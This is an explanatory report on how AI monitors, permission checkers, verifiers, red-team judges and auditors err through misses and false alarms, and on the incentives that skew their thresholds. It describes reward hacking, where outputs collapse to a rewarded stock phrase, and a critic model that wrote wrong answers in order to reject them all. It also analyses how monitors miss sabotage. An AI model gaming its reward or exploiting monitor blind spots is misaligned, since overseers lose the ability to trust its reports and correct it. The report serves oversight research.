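# Misses and False Alarms in AI Oversight: Which Way AI Monitors, Judges, Red Teams and Auditors Err

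## Two ways an overseer can be wrong

AI oversight means checking what AI systems write and do, so that someone can stop or correct anything unacceptable. People did most of the checking when models only answered questions. Many models now work as agents that run commands, change software and carry out research, producing more than any staff could read, and developers have passed much of the checking to other models. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that people at Anthropic review about 0.0001% or less of what the company's internal agents do.

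In this report, an overseer is any model or person whose job is to check an AI system's outputs or actions. A flag is an overseer's report that something is wrong, and a block or a failing grade counts as one. An overseer can fail to flag a real problem, which is a miss, or flag something acceptable, which is a false alarm. Older literature calls these errors of omission and commission.

### Four places where AI is checked

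Monitors watch what agents do. Some check actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a permission checker, a model that approves or blocks a coding agent's proposed action in place of the user. A miss is a dangerous command that the checker lets run, such as one that mass-deletes shared files after a vague request to tidy up, and a false alarm is a harmless command that it blocks. Other monitors review work afterwards. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* examines a setup in which models flag suspicious transcripts of agents' work and people judge the flagged activity. A miss in this setup is sabotage that never reaches those people.

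Training relies on overseers too. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The scorer may be a reward model, trained to predict what people prefer, or a verifier, which compares the answer with a key or runs tests on it. A wrong answer that earns the reward is a miss, and a right answer that earns nothing is a false alarm. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, gives examples of both. A checker that matches strings may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2", and some language-model judges approve a response that is just a colon.

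A red team attacks a model to find out whether it can be made to do harm. Usually a judge, often another model, then decides whether each attack worked, and each success counts as a flag against the model. The red team commits a miss when it overlooks a weakness, and the judge commits one when it passes a harmful reply as safe. False alarms are common enough to distort results. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test system that recorded many successful attacks, most of which were actually refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) collects similar cases, including a judge that counted replies containing only an end-of-text marker as successful attacks.

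Auditors judge a whole model or company. *AuditBench* (2026) describes an exercise in which four teams examined a model with an implanted hidden objective. Three teams found it, and the fourth missed it. A false alarm would be a report of a hidden objective in a model that has none, and an exercise can hardly produce one if every team gets the model with the implanted objective.

### Opposite names for the same error

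A "false positive" can be either a miss or a false alarm, depending on what the checker counts as a positive. Anthropic's permission checker counts danger as the positive, so a false positive is a false alarm, in which it blocks a harmless action. Gupta and Joshi count a correct answer as the positive, so a false positive is a miss, in which a wrong answer is rewarded. They cite a language-model verifier with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. This verifier accepted a third of the wrong answers, but a reader used to monitors would think it raised too many false alarms.

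The meaning of recall can reverse in the same way. The survey reports that rule-based answer checkers have an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93 on mathematics, where recall is the share of correct answers they accept. They therefore reject 7 to 14% of correct answers, which is their false-alarm rate. This recall doesn't measure how many wrong answers they catch.

Even within one field, papers use "false positive" and "false negative" in opposite ways. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) also checks mathematics, but calls the acceptance of an invalid proof a false negative. Among studies of language models as judges, *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) treats a valid output as the positive, while *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) treats a failure as the positive. Financial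 auditors use clearer terms. *AS 2315*, the standard on sampling from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, uses "incorrect acceptance" and "incorrect rejection", which are hard to reverse by accident. This report uses "miss" and "false alarm" for the same reason, and gives every source's figures in those terms, whatever labels the source used.

Both terms assume that somebody knows the right answer, which is sometimes debatable. Sun's verifier rejected one proof that experts accept. It objected that the argument fails in a case that the stated definition allows but that experts exclude by unwritten convention. Judged by the experts' verdict, the rejection is a false alarm, but a stricter reader might consider the objection fair.

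### Counting the errors

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 transcripts, of which 10 contain real misbehaviour. It flags 28, and 8 of those flags are right. The other 20 flags are false alarms, and the 2 transcripts with misbehaviour that it didn't flag are misses. It correctly passes the remaining 970.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How common real problems are among the items checked | 10 of 1,000, or 1% |
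| Sensitivity | Share of real problems that the overseer flags | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| Miss rate | Share of real problems that it does not flag | 2 of 10, or 20% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of acceptable items that it flags | 20 of 990, or 2% |
| Precision | Share of flags that point to a real problem | 8 of 28, or 29% |
| Threshold | How likely a problem must seem before the overseer flags it | Not visible in the counts |

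Even in this small case, which error is more common depends on whether we compare counts or rates. False alarms outnumber misses ten to one, but the miss rate is ten times the false-alarm rate. Accuracy is even less helpful, because the monitor is right about 978 transcripts, while a monitor that never flagged anything would be right about 990.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

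precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If the same 10 bad transcripts were spread over 10,000 instead of 1,000 and the monitor stayed the same, precision would drop from 29% to about 4%. The formula also explains the misleading jailbreak count in *Agentic Security*, which puts the usual phrase-matching scorers at a sensitivity of roughly 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of roughly 0.3. At those rates, if one attack in ten really works, three out of four reported successes are false.

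The share of transcripts a monitor flags is also a poor estimate of the share that are bad. The example monitor flags 2.8% of transcripts when 1% are bad. Shen and colleagues correct for this by estimating the judge's two error rates together with the true failure rate. Their method needs a set of items that people have labelled, including items the judge passed.

### Poor discrimination and a skewed threshold

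Two different faults can lie behind a high miss rate. The overseer may be unable to tell good from bad, which is poor discrimination. Or it may see the difference well enough and flag too rarely, which is a skewed threshold. (A threshold can equally be skewed towards flagging too often.)

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human observers, separates the two. It supposes that every item gives the overseer some amount of evidence of a problem. Acceptable items cluster around a low value and bad items around a higher one, the clusters overlap, and the overseer flags whatever lies above its threshold. The distance between the clusters, in units of their spread, is written *d′* and measures discrimination. The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them is the criterion, *c*. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the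 standard formulas. With *H* for the share of real problems flagged, *FA* for the false-alarm rate, and *z* for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)]

A positive *c* means reluctance to flag. The monitor in the example has a *d′* of about 2.9 and a *c* of about 0.6. (Signal detection researchers call *d′* "sensitivity". Here that word keeps the meaning it has in the table.)

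Holding *d′* fixed and sliding the threshold traces a curve, on which each false-alarm rate goes with one miss rate. Here are four points on the example monitor's curve, next to the curve of a monitor with better discrimination:

| False-alarm rate | Miss rate at *d′* = 2.9 | Miss rate at *d′* = 3.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58% | 21% |
| 0.5% | 37% | 9% |
| 2% | 20% | 3% |
| 10% | 5% | under 1% |

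Moving up or down a column reduces one error but increases the other, and only a move to the right-hand column can reduce both. The numbers are calculated from two bell curves of equal width, an assumption that may not hold for real overseers. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) gives a version for unequal widths. It also explains how confidence ratings give several points on the curve that shows the trade-off between the two errors, while yes-or-no answers give only one.

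Jain and colleagues asked 14 language models whether feedback on students' faulty programs was valid. Most models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught under 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a model could miss most of it and still have high overall accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback. Those rates give a *d′* of about 1.1, roughly the same as for a judge that catches 25% of invalid feedback and rejects 4% of valid feedback. On these figures, Gemini caught more errors mainly because it rejected more feedback overall, and it was hardly better at telling good feedback from bad.

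An overseer's threshold can also shift toward more false alarms. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models audit restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's requirements or broke one of them. Some recommendations came with an account of the checks that the recommending model had supposedly made. As these accounts grew more elaborate, the overseers still caught practically every error, but their false-alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%. Pooled discrimination (*d′*) ended slightly higher, at 2.68 compared with 2.42, while the threshold (*c*) fell from −0.94 to −1.58. The evidence of each error was always in view, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when errors are well hidden. The estimate of *d′* is also rough because there were so few misses. Chen and colleagues recommend a more capable overseer when discrimination is weak and recalibration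 when the threshold is skewed. They calculate that the extra suspicion is worthwhile only if a miss does about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm.

Developers sometimes change how readily an overseer flags actions and how well it tells dangerous actions from ordinary ones at the same time. Anthropic's permission checker has a fast first stage, set to err towards blocking, and a second stage that reasons at length about the actions the first one flags. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The full pipeline blocked 0.4% and missed 17%. The reasoning improved discrimination, raising *d′* from about 2.9 to 3.6. The whole gain came as fewer false alarms, because the second stage sees only flagged actions and so can remove flags but not add them. The miss rates come from just 52 actions.

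Some experimental evidence also supports treating the threshold as separate from discrimination. Dong and colleagues trained four models to imitate copies of themselves that had been nudged towards acting, and the models' thresholds shifted with no significant change in discrimination. The study was about when an agent should act, so it applies to overseers only by analogy. Red-teaming studies often don't report the threshold they used. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) ran eight evaluators on identical outputs and found that the choice of evaluator and cutoff changed the measured rate of successful attacks and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust.

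### Why misses tend to be silent

Someone usually checks a false alarm. The user whose command the checker blocked, or the reviewer who opens a flagged transcript, looks again and finds nothing wrong. The PCAOB standard relies on this. After an incorrect rejection, further procedures would ordinarily lead the auditor to the right conclusion, so the audit is less efficient but still effective. An incorrect acceptance does not prompt a second look. In the 1,000-transcript example, the two misses are among 972 unflagged transcripts and look like the rest.

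Researchers call this one-sided feedback, and it is why developers plant a known number of bad transcripts. OpenAI has also reported that its monitor flags everything employees flag independently, but GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

Whether an error goes unnoticed depends on the setup around the overseer, though, and some setups hide false alarms just as well as misses. During training, nobody reads the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that went back through 226,000 of them and found that 38.5% were correct. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50. Misses in training can become easy to notice once the model learns to exploit them. When one judge rewarded stock openings, 94% of the outputs turned into the phrase "Thought Process:".

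### What would count as evidence

The question is whether training and incentives push overseers towards silence, towards alarm, or in no consistent direction. The most direct evidence comes from tests on items of known quality. A high miss rate with a very low false-alarm rate points to a bias towards silence, and the reverse pattern points to a bias towards alarm. If both rates are high, the main problem is poor discrimination, which no change of threshold can fix. Finding the cause requires comparing the same overseer, or similar people, before and after somebody raises the penalty for false alarms. If *c* rises and *d′* doesn't change, the penalty has made overseers more reluctant to flag problems, whereas if both error rates fall, it has improved their discrimination.

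Counts of flags from systems in use are much weaker evidence, since they leave out whatever nobody flagged. Whether a tendency toward misses or false alarms is a fault depends on how much harm each error does. A monitor with 29% precision may be set exactly right if a single miss could be a catastrophe. For the same reason, it matters which error does more damage to a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe.

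## Why incentives might favour silence or alarm

How readily an overseer should flag depends on what each error costs. Suppose it puts the probability of a problem at *p*. If it flags the item, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − *p*, so flagging costs (1 − *p*) × C_FA on average, where C_FA is the cost of one false alarm. Passing the item costs *p* × C_miss on average. Flagging is cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × C_FA < *p* × C_miss,

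which rearranges to

*p* > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

Elkan (2001) derived a more general version in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, which also allows for the costs of correct decisions. In the simpler version, the best threshold depends only on the ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm. If a miss is much worse, the threshold can be far below 50%. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment even when it is probably legitimate. OpenAI uses a similar calculation to decide which comments an automated code reviewer should make.

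### Whose costs count

An overseer responds to the penalties it faces itself, which may have little to do with the harm its errors do to other people. Suppose a rater loses 1 point for each false alarm and 10 points for each miss her employer discovers. The employer checks every flag but audits only 2% of the unflagged items, so she loses an average of 0.2 points per miss. She therefore does best to flag an item only when she is more than 1/(1 + 0.2), or 83%, certain of a problem. If the employer audited everything, her threshold would be 1/(1 + 10), or 9%.

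The next table applies the same penalties to the monitor from the 1,000-transcript example, where *d′* is 2.9 and the base rate is 1%.

| Share of unflagged items audited | Average cost of a miss | Best threshold | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 9% | 25% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 1 | 50% | 55% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 0.2 | 83% | 75% | 0.02% |
| 0% | 0 | Never flag | 100% | 0% |

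The monitor is equally good at telling bad transcripts from good ones in every row. With 2% auditing, it would flag two or three of the 1,000 transcripts and nearly always be right, so anyone who judged it by precision would think it excellent. But it would miss seven or eight of the ten bad transcripts. The employer could bring the threshold back to 9% without more auditing by setting the penalty at 500 points for each miss that an audit finds, although people may not accept such a large and rarely applied penalty.

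A limit on false alarms alone has the same weakness in an extreme form. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) points out that a classifier can satisfy such a limit by never flagging anything.

Even without a special penalty for false alarms, training can make an overseer report too few problems. Standard methods aim for accuracy, which treats misses and false alarms as equally bad and sets the threshold for flagging an item at a 50% probability of a problem. Elkan notes that when problems are rare, a common method of building decision trees often produces a tree that labels every item good. Developers can train on a more even mix of good and bad items instead, but the overseer then expects too many problems and, unless its probabilities are corrected, raises far too many false alarms. Suppose half the training items were bad and the overseer reports a 90% probability of a problem.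 If only 1% of items are bad in use, Elkan's correction for the change in base rate lowers that probability to about 8%.

### Learning from flags alone

An overseer usually has to learn from feedback how likely a problem is. If that feedback is one-sided, covering only the cases it flags, the overseer never learns about its misses. *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) gives the standard model. A learner sees apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each one. Only tasting shows whether an apple was good. Flagging corresponds to tasting, because it leads to a check. Tasting a rotten apple is like a false alarm, and discarding a good one is like a miss.

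*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) shows how lopsided the learning problem can be. Suppose exactly one kind of item is a problem, and the overseer does not know which. With full feedback, it can pass everything until it misses a problem, then flag that kind from then on. If feedback follows only flags, the overseer learns nothing from the miss and the same kind can keep getting through. The unavoidable mistakes then grow with the square root of the number of items. Now suppose instead that exactly one kind is acceptable. The overseer can flag everything and learn from its first false alarm which kind to pass, so it never makes more than one mistake. Most AI oversight is closer to the first case, because problems are rare.

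A small example shows how an overseer can drift towards silence. Suppose it keeps flagging a kind of item as long as at least a quarter of the flags people checked were right, and it first looks at its record after five checked flags. Scripts that change access permissions are bad 40% of the time, so it should flag them. But about a third of the time, by chance, no more than one of the first five flags will be right. The overseer then stops flagging these scripts, and people stop checking them. Its record therefore never changes, and it misses every bad script from then on.

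The opposite error, flagging a kind of item that should pass, corrects itself. If a kind of item is bad only 5% of the time but the overseer's first flags happen to be right, the overseer keeps flagging it, false alarms accumulate, and the share of correct flags soon falls below a quarter. Over many kinds of item, the overseer eventually stops flagging those it should pass, but it also permanently stops flagging some of the dangerous ones.

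*Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) proved that this can happen even to a learner that starts with a random sample of fully labelled items. In its construction, a tenth of the items have nothing in common with the rest and belong only slightly above the threshold. The starting sample has a fixed chance of making them look slightly below it. If that happens, the learner gets no more labels for them, and its losses keep growing in proportion to time, however much it learns about the other items.

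Random checks of unflagged items solve the problem. If auditors check 2% of the unflagged scripts in the example, they will read about 20 of the next 1,000 and find about 8 bad ones. A record of one in five becomes 9 in 25, or 36%, and the overseer starts flagging again. The method of Helmbold and colleagues similarly turns some passes into flags at random, but less often over time.

A short calculation shows how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose there are *T* items, auditors check a share *e* of those that the overseer passes, and the overseer would need to learn from *M* misses. There will be at most *eT* checks. Each of the *M* lessons takes about 1/*e* misses before a check happens to catch one, which makes *M*/*e* misses in all. The total, *eT* + *M*/*e*, is smallest when *e* = √(*M*/*T*), and it then equals 2√(*TM*). The same term appears in the guarantee that Helmbold and colleagues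 proved. As Raman and colleagues restate it, the expected number of mistakes is at most

M_FA + 2√(*T* × M_miss),

where M_FA and M_miss are the most false alarms and misses that the learner would make with full feedback. For a learner that would make at most 10 of each, the guarantee over 10,000 items rises from 20 mistakes to about 640, and the best share to check is about 3%. The formula counts an unnecessary check as a mistake, which is too harsh if the check only takes up an auditor's time.

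Random checking isn't always the best remedy. Jiang and colleagues report that it did worse than a simple learner that never explored in Sculley's study of spam filters. Jiang and colleagues' method focuses checks on unfamiliar items by flagging an item whenever its estimate plus a margin for uncertainty is above the threshold. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* later showed that a learner can manage without randomness.

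### Estimating the misses

Selective checking also distorts measurements of how good an overseer is. In medicine this is called verification bias, and Begg and Greenes proposed the usual correction in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 500 patients have a scan. The scan flags 100 patients, 75 of them have a biopsy, and 50 of those 75 have the disease. Only 40 of the 400 patients the scan doesn't flag have a biopsy, and 5 of those 40 have the disease.

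Among patients who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity of 91%, and gave false alarms for 25 of 60 healthy patients (42%). To correct these figures, we scale the flagged and unflagged groups up to their full sizes. Two-thirds of the 100 flagged patients is about 67 cases, and one-eighth of the 400 others is 50. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cases, a sensitivity of 57%, and its false-alarm rate was about 9%. The uncorrected figures overstated both rates, making a scan that missed many cases and raised few false alarms look like nearly the opposite.

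The correction assumes that only the scan result affected who had a biopsy. It is also unreliable when checks find few misses. If doctors had found one case among the 40 instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 87%, and with none it would have been 100%. AI overseers often face much lower base rates than this. In the 1,000-transcript example, an auditor who read 2% of the 972 unflagged transcripts, or about 19, would have about a 4% chance of finding either of the two misses. An audit of that size could easily make it seem that the monitor misses nothing, which is another reason to plant known bad items.

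### When the flag hides the answer

In the cases discussed so far, a flag leads to a check, but sometimes a flag prevents one. Raman and colleagues give the example of spam filters, since users rarely look at what the filter removes. The filter gets feedback when it lets spam through but not when it deletes a real message. The drift described above then runs in reverse, and an overseer that wrongly flags some kind of item may never get the feedback needed to correct the error.

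Bail is the best-known example. If a judge releases a defendant who then fails to appear in court, everyone can see the miss, but no one can know whether a defendant the judge jailed would have appeared. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) named this kind of data, in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. Standard statistical adjustments often can't repair such data, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018). D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, treats the problem as a central obstacle to testing AI in high-stakes work that people now do.

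One way round this problem is to compare strict and lenient overseers. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied 758,027 arrests in New York City, where cases go to whichever judge is on duty. Strict and lenient judges therefore see similar defendants, so the people lenient judges release show what the stricter judges' extra detainees would probably have done. The comparison also separates how strict judges are from how well they identify risky defendants. Judges in the second most lenient fifth could have made all their extra detentions, relative to the most lenient fifth, from the riskiest 12% of defendants. Only a third came from that group, so these judges often jailed the wrong people. Developers could do the same with AI monitors by randomly assigning transcripts to a strict or a lenient version and checking the strict version's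 extra flags.

### Crying wolf

Penalties can also push overseers towards alarm if they apply to misses discovered later but not to false alarms. Banks that must report suspected money laundering are in this position. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models a bank that can pay to monitor a transaction for imperfect signs of laundering. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which takes staff time. The government investigates and fines the bank if it finds laundering that the bank did not report, but there is no fine for reporting an innocent customer. A report is only a yes or no, so the bank can't convey how suspicious it is.

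In an invented example, one transaction in 100 is laundering, and the sign is right 90% of the time. The probability of laundering is therefore 8.3% after a suspicious sign and 0.11% after a reassuring one. Monitoring costs $5 and a report costs $100. The government bases its effort on how useful the reports are, and as long as they are informative, it uncovers 1% of unreported laundering.

| Fine for a miss | What the bank does | Share of transactions reported | Precision of reports |
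|---|---|---|---|
| Under about $20,000 | Does not monitor or report | 0% | None filed |
| $176,000 to $8.9 million | Monitors and reports after a suspicious sign | 11% | 8.3% |
| Over $8.9 million | Reports everything | 100% | 1% |

Avoiding a small fine isn't worth the cost of monitoring, while a moderate fine leads the bank to monitor transactions and choose which ones to report. For fines between $20,000 and $176,000, the model doesn't settle into one pattern. Once the fine is over $8.9 million, even a 0.11% chance of laundering justifies a $100 report, so the bank reports everything. The government learns nothing from these reports because their precision equals the base rate. With these numbers, the government would prosecute 67% of laundering under a moderate fine, but only 9% when the bank reports everything, the same share as when the bank reports nothing.

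Takáts proposes lowering the fines or charging a fee for each report, which amounts to a penalty for false alarms. He also concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because greater harm leads the government to investigate more. An unreported case is then more likely to come to light, so the bank's expected penalty rises even if the fine stays the same. If reporting costs the bank too little compared with monitoring, any fine large enough to make it monitor also makes it report everything. This is a concern with AI overseers, because a model can raise a flag with almost no effort.

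The argument depends on all reports being alike. If the bank could attach a probability to each one, investigators could start with the most suspicious, and the extra reports would do much less harm. A monitor that gives suspicion scores can avoid much of the problem in the same way, provided the penalties don't also inflate the scores. Evidence from real banks is mixed. Takáts found that US reports kept rising after prosecutions peaked in 1999, but Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, found that the increase in reports caused by inspections of Italian banks was not limited to low-quality ones.

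### The error that people can see

The rater and the bank both follow the rule that overseers avoid the error that others can see and trace to them. In the threshold formula, each cost is the penalty for an error multiplied by the chance that someone discovers it and blames the overseer. The rater keeps quiet because an audit finds only 2% of her misses. The bank's misses are discovered even less often, but the fine can be large enough to outweigh that, and a false alarm only means paperwork.

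Regulators may behave in a similar way. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk* (Leaver, 2002) modelled officials on short contracts who care about their professional reputations. In the model, companies publicise decisions that go against them, so the officials favour the companies more often than they should. In the published version, *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2009), data on US utility regulators fitted this account better than the theory that industry had captured the agencies.

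A model has no career to protect, so the rule can affect it only through the rewards it gets in training or through developers who adjust it after complaints. Penalties may also change how well a monitor discriminates, as well as its threshold. In Takáts's model, moderate fines improve discrimination by making the bank monitor when it otherwise wouldn't. A test of the rule therefore has to measure both misses and false alarms.

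### Predictions for the four places

Permission checkers are likely to drift towards silence, because users notice a wrongful block immediately, while a dangerous action that the checker allows may do no visible harm for a long time. New versions will probably have fewer false alarms and, unless they get better at telling dangerous actions from safe ones, more misses, until a serious incident draws attention to the misses and reverses the trend. Monitors that review transcripts afterwards are likely to lean towards alarm if people ignore most of their flags. At Anthropic, people read only a tiny fraction of the flags, so a false alarm does almost no harm. If a developer had people read far more of the flags and retuned the monitor on the results, the rule implies that the monitor would miss more planted bad transcripts.

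Whether training makes a verifier lean towards silence or alarm should depend on how developers reward it. Rewarding accuracy on a balanced set of labelled answers penalises misses and false alarms equally, so it should produce no strong lean. If developers punish wrongful rejections more heavily, or if wrong answers are rare in the set, the verifier should become quieter. But a verifier can also be quiet when nobody has punished it for false alarms. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026), two small language models looked for errors in their own answers to olympiad mathematics problems. About 96 to 97% of their flags were right, but they caught only 9 to 13% of the wrong answers. Those figures imply a false-alarm rate below 1% and a criterion, *c*, of about 2, which indicates a strong reluctance to flag. Xu and colleagues took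 these measurements before they trained the models, so the penalties in their experiment can't explain the result.

During training, a verifier that rejects a correct answer deprives the model of a chance to learn from it, but one that passes a wrong answer rewards the model, which then produces more answers like it (Xu and colleagues call these "attractors"). The verifier's miss rate should therefore rise during training even if the verifier never changes, and the share of answers it passes should grow faster than the share that are correct. Xu and colleagues propose learning only from rejections. Averaged over five benchmarks, the smaller model trained this way solved about 53% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with about 49% under a standard method that also rewards passes. The larger model solved 52%, compared with 48%. On the olympiad problems, where the verifier missed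 most of the errors, the smaller model gained less than a percentage point and the larger one did slightly worse.

What a red team reports probably depends on how the developer treats its reports. If the developer pays for every claimed success and checks few of them, it is likely to get many false alarms. If it checks each claim closely and thinks less of a team whose claims fail, the team is likely to hold back doubtful findings, including some real ones. An in-house team whose findings can delay a product launch has an extra reason to stay quiet, since colleagues will challenge every flag but may never hear of a weakness the team overlooked. A developer could test this by giving similar teams the same model with planted weaknesses and varying only the share of claims it checks.

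Auditors are likely to lean towards silence when only the company under audit is watching them. The company disputes an unwelcome finding at once, but a miss becomes visible only if something goes wrong and someone traces it back to the audit. Heavy penalties for misses are likely to push auditors towards alarm instead. Takáts suggests that US financial auditors might respond to the tougher penalties of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 by reporting so many items as important that readers could no longer pick out the ones that mattered. A test of this effect in AI audits would use some models with a hidden objective and some without, and penalise only some of the auditors for misses. If the effect holds, the auditors who face the penalty will report more hidden objectives in both kinds of model.

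## Experiments that change how AI critics are rewarded

If an overseer's threshold depends on how each kind of error affects its reward, changing the reward should move the threshold. Yang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) by training a 7-billion-parameter model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. Each critique discusses one answer and ends with a verdict of right or wrong. A program checks the verdict against the answer key, and a mistaken verdict earns nothing.

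In the standard version, a correct verdict earned 0.7 whichever way it went. Two variants paid more for one kind of correct verdict than for the other. By the threshold formula, a critic that earns R_pass for passing a right answer and R_fail for failing a wrong one should fail an answer with probability of error *p* when

*p* > R_pass / (R_pass + R_fail).

| Reward for passing a right answer | Reward for failing a wrong answer | Fail above this probability of error | Misses | False alarms |
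|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 50% | Baseline | Baseline |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 43% | Fewer | More |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% | More | Fewer |

The observed results, in the last two columns, match the prediction. Yang and colleagues report that the 0.6/0.8 reward raised precision and lowered recall, but they count right answers as the positives. This means that the answers the critic passed were more often right, but it passed fewer of the right answers. Their test sets hold equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so these changes mean that the miss rate fell and the false-alarm rate rose.

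The formula also predicts the rough size of the shift. On MATH-500, the standard critic was correct 84.6% of the time, which means miss and false alarm rates of about 15% each if it didn't lean either way. If the critic were just as good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, a threshold of 43% would give about 12% misses and 19% false alarms, and a threshold of 57% would give about 19% misses and 12% false alarms.

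A tilted reward doesn't always have this effect. Yang and colleagues trained with GRPO, a common algorithm that compares the outputs in a group and rescales their rewards by how much they vary. If a group contained only critiques of one answer, the rescaling would cancel the difference between 0.6 and 0.8. They put answers and critiques into the same groups, which preserves the difference.

### What the critic sees in training

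The mix of good and bad work affects which way a critic errs as much as the reward does. Only about 10% of the model's answers were right early in training, and still only about 45% late in training. In a random sample of the early answers, wrong answers are nine times as common as right ones, so catching one percentage point more of the wrong answers brings nine times as much reward as passing one point more of the right ones. The critic therefore has good reason to fail any answer it can't judge. In monitoring, by contrast, problems are usually rare, so training for accuracy favours not flagging anything.

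Yang and colleagues tried two remedies. The first kept only one right and one wrong answer to each question. The second kept a random sample but divided the reward for each verdict by how common that kind of answer was. If 10% of answers were right, correctly passing an answer would earn 3.5 and correctly failing one would earn 0.39. The critic would then gain by failing an answer only if it were more than 90% sure the answer was wrong. Because 90% of answers are wrong in this example, a critic with no evidence about an answer would gain nothing by favoring either verdict. On balanced tests, the critic's average accuracy was 74.9% with random sampling, 77.4% with the adjusted rewards and 78.6% with the balanced sample.

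In one run by Yang and colleagues, the model seems to have changed the mix of right and wrong answers itself. It was rewarded only for its critiques, but it also wrote the answers it criticised. It apparently learned to write wrong answers, which is easy, and then reject them all. Such a critic has no misses on its own training data, and no false alarms because there are no right answers to reject. The problem did not arise when the model was also rewarded for right answers. When only critiques were rewarded, training worked much better with answers prepared in advance. A critic's record is therefore poor evidence of its quality if the critic can influence the work it checks.

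Rewarding only the verdict also means that critiques with bad reasoning often earn the full reward, since a coin toss would get half the verdicts right on a balanced sample. Yang and colleagues tried adding a bonus for critiques that led to a right answer when the model revised its work. The bonus was up to 0.7 after a verdict of "wrong" but only up to 0.1 after a verdict of "right". As a result, a false alarm can lower the critic's reward only slightly. If the revised answer stays right, the critic earns 0.7 for calling a right answer wrong and 0.8 for calling it right. The bonus improved the critic's overall performance, but that doesn't show whether false alarms became more or less common.

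### A penalty for invented flaws

Written proofs are harder to check because there is often no short answer to compare with a key. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that language models without special training often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. The researchers, at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, had mathematicians score model-written proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a proof with minor errors got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. They then trained a verifier with the reward

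1 − |*s′* − *s*|,

where *s′* is the verifier's score and *s* is the mathematicians' score. Under this reward, the verifier does best to give full marks whenever it thinks a proof is more likely than not to be flawless, so the reward has no built-in lean.

However, this reward doesn't depend on the reasons for the score. If a proof deserves 0, a verifier can earn the full reward by giving it 0 and describing a flaw that doesn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the reported flaws are real and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, which ranges from 0 to 1. On held-out proofs, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before.

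A penalty for invented flaws could also discourage a verifier from reporting real flaws that it isn't sure about. This is a reasonable worry because the meta-verifier is instructed to treat an analysis that reports no flaws as reasonable, even when the proof contains obvious errors, so only the score part of the reward penalizes a verifier for reporting none. The meta-verifier rates an analysis 0 if all the reported flaws are invented and 0.5 if only some are.

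We can work out what a verifier should do under these rules. In the first two rows below, it suspects one flaw and must decide whether to report it and lower the score.

| What the verifier suspects | Report it if the score alone counts | Report it if the meta-verifier's rating also counts |
|---|---|---|
| One fatal flaw | Above 50% | Above 50% |
| One minor flaw | Above 50% | Above 67% |
| Another flaw that would not change the score | Makes no difference | Only if certain |

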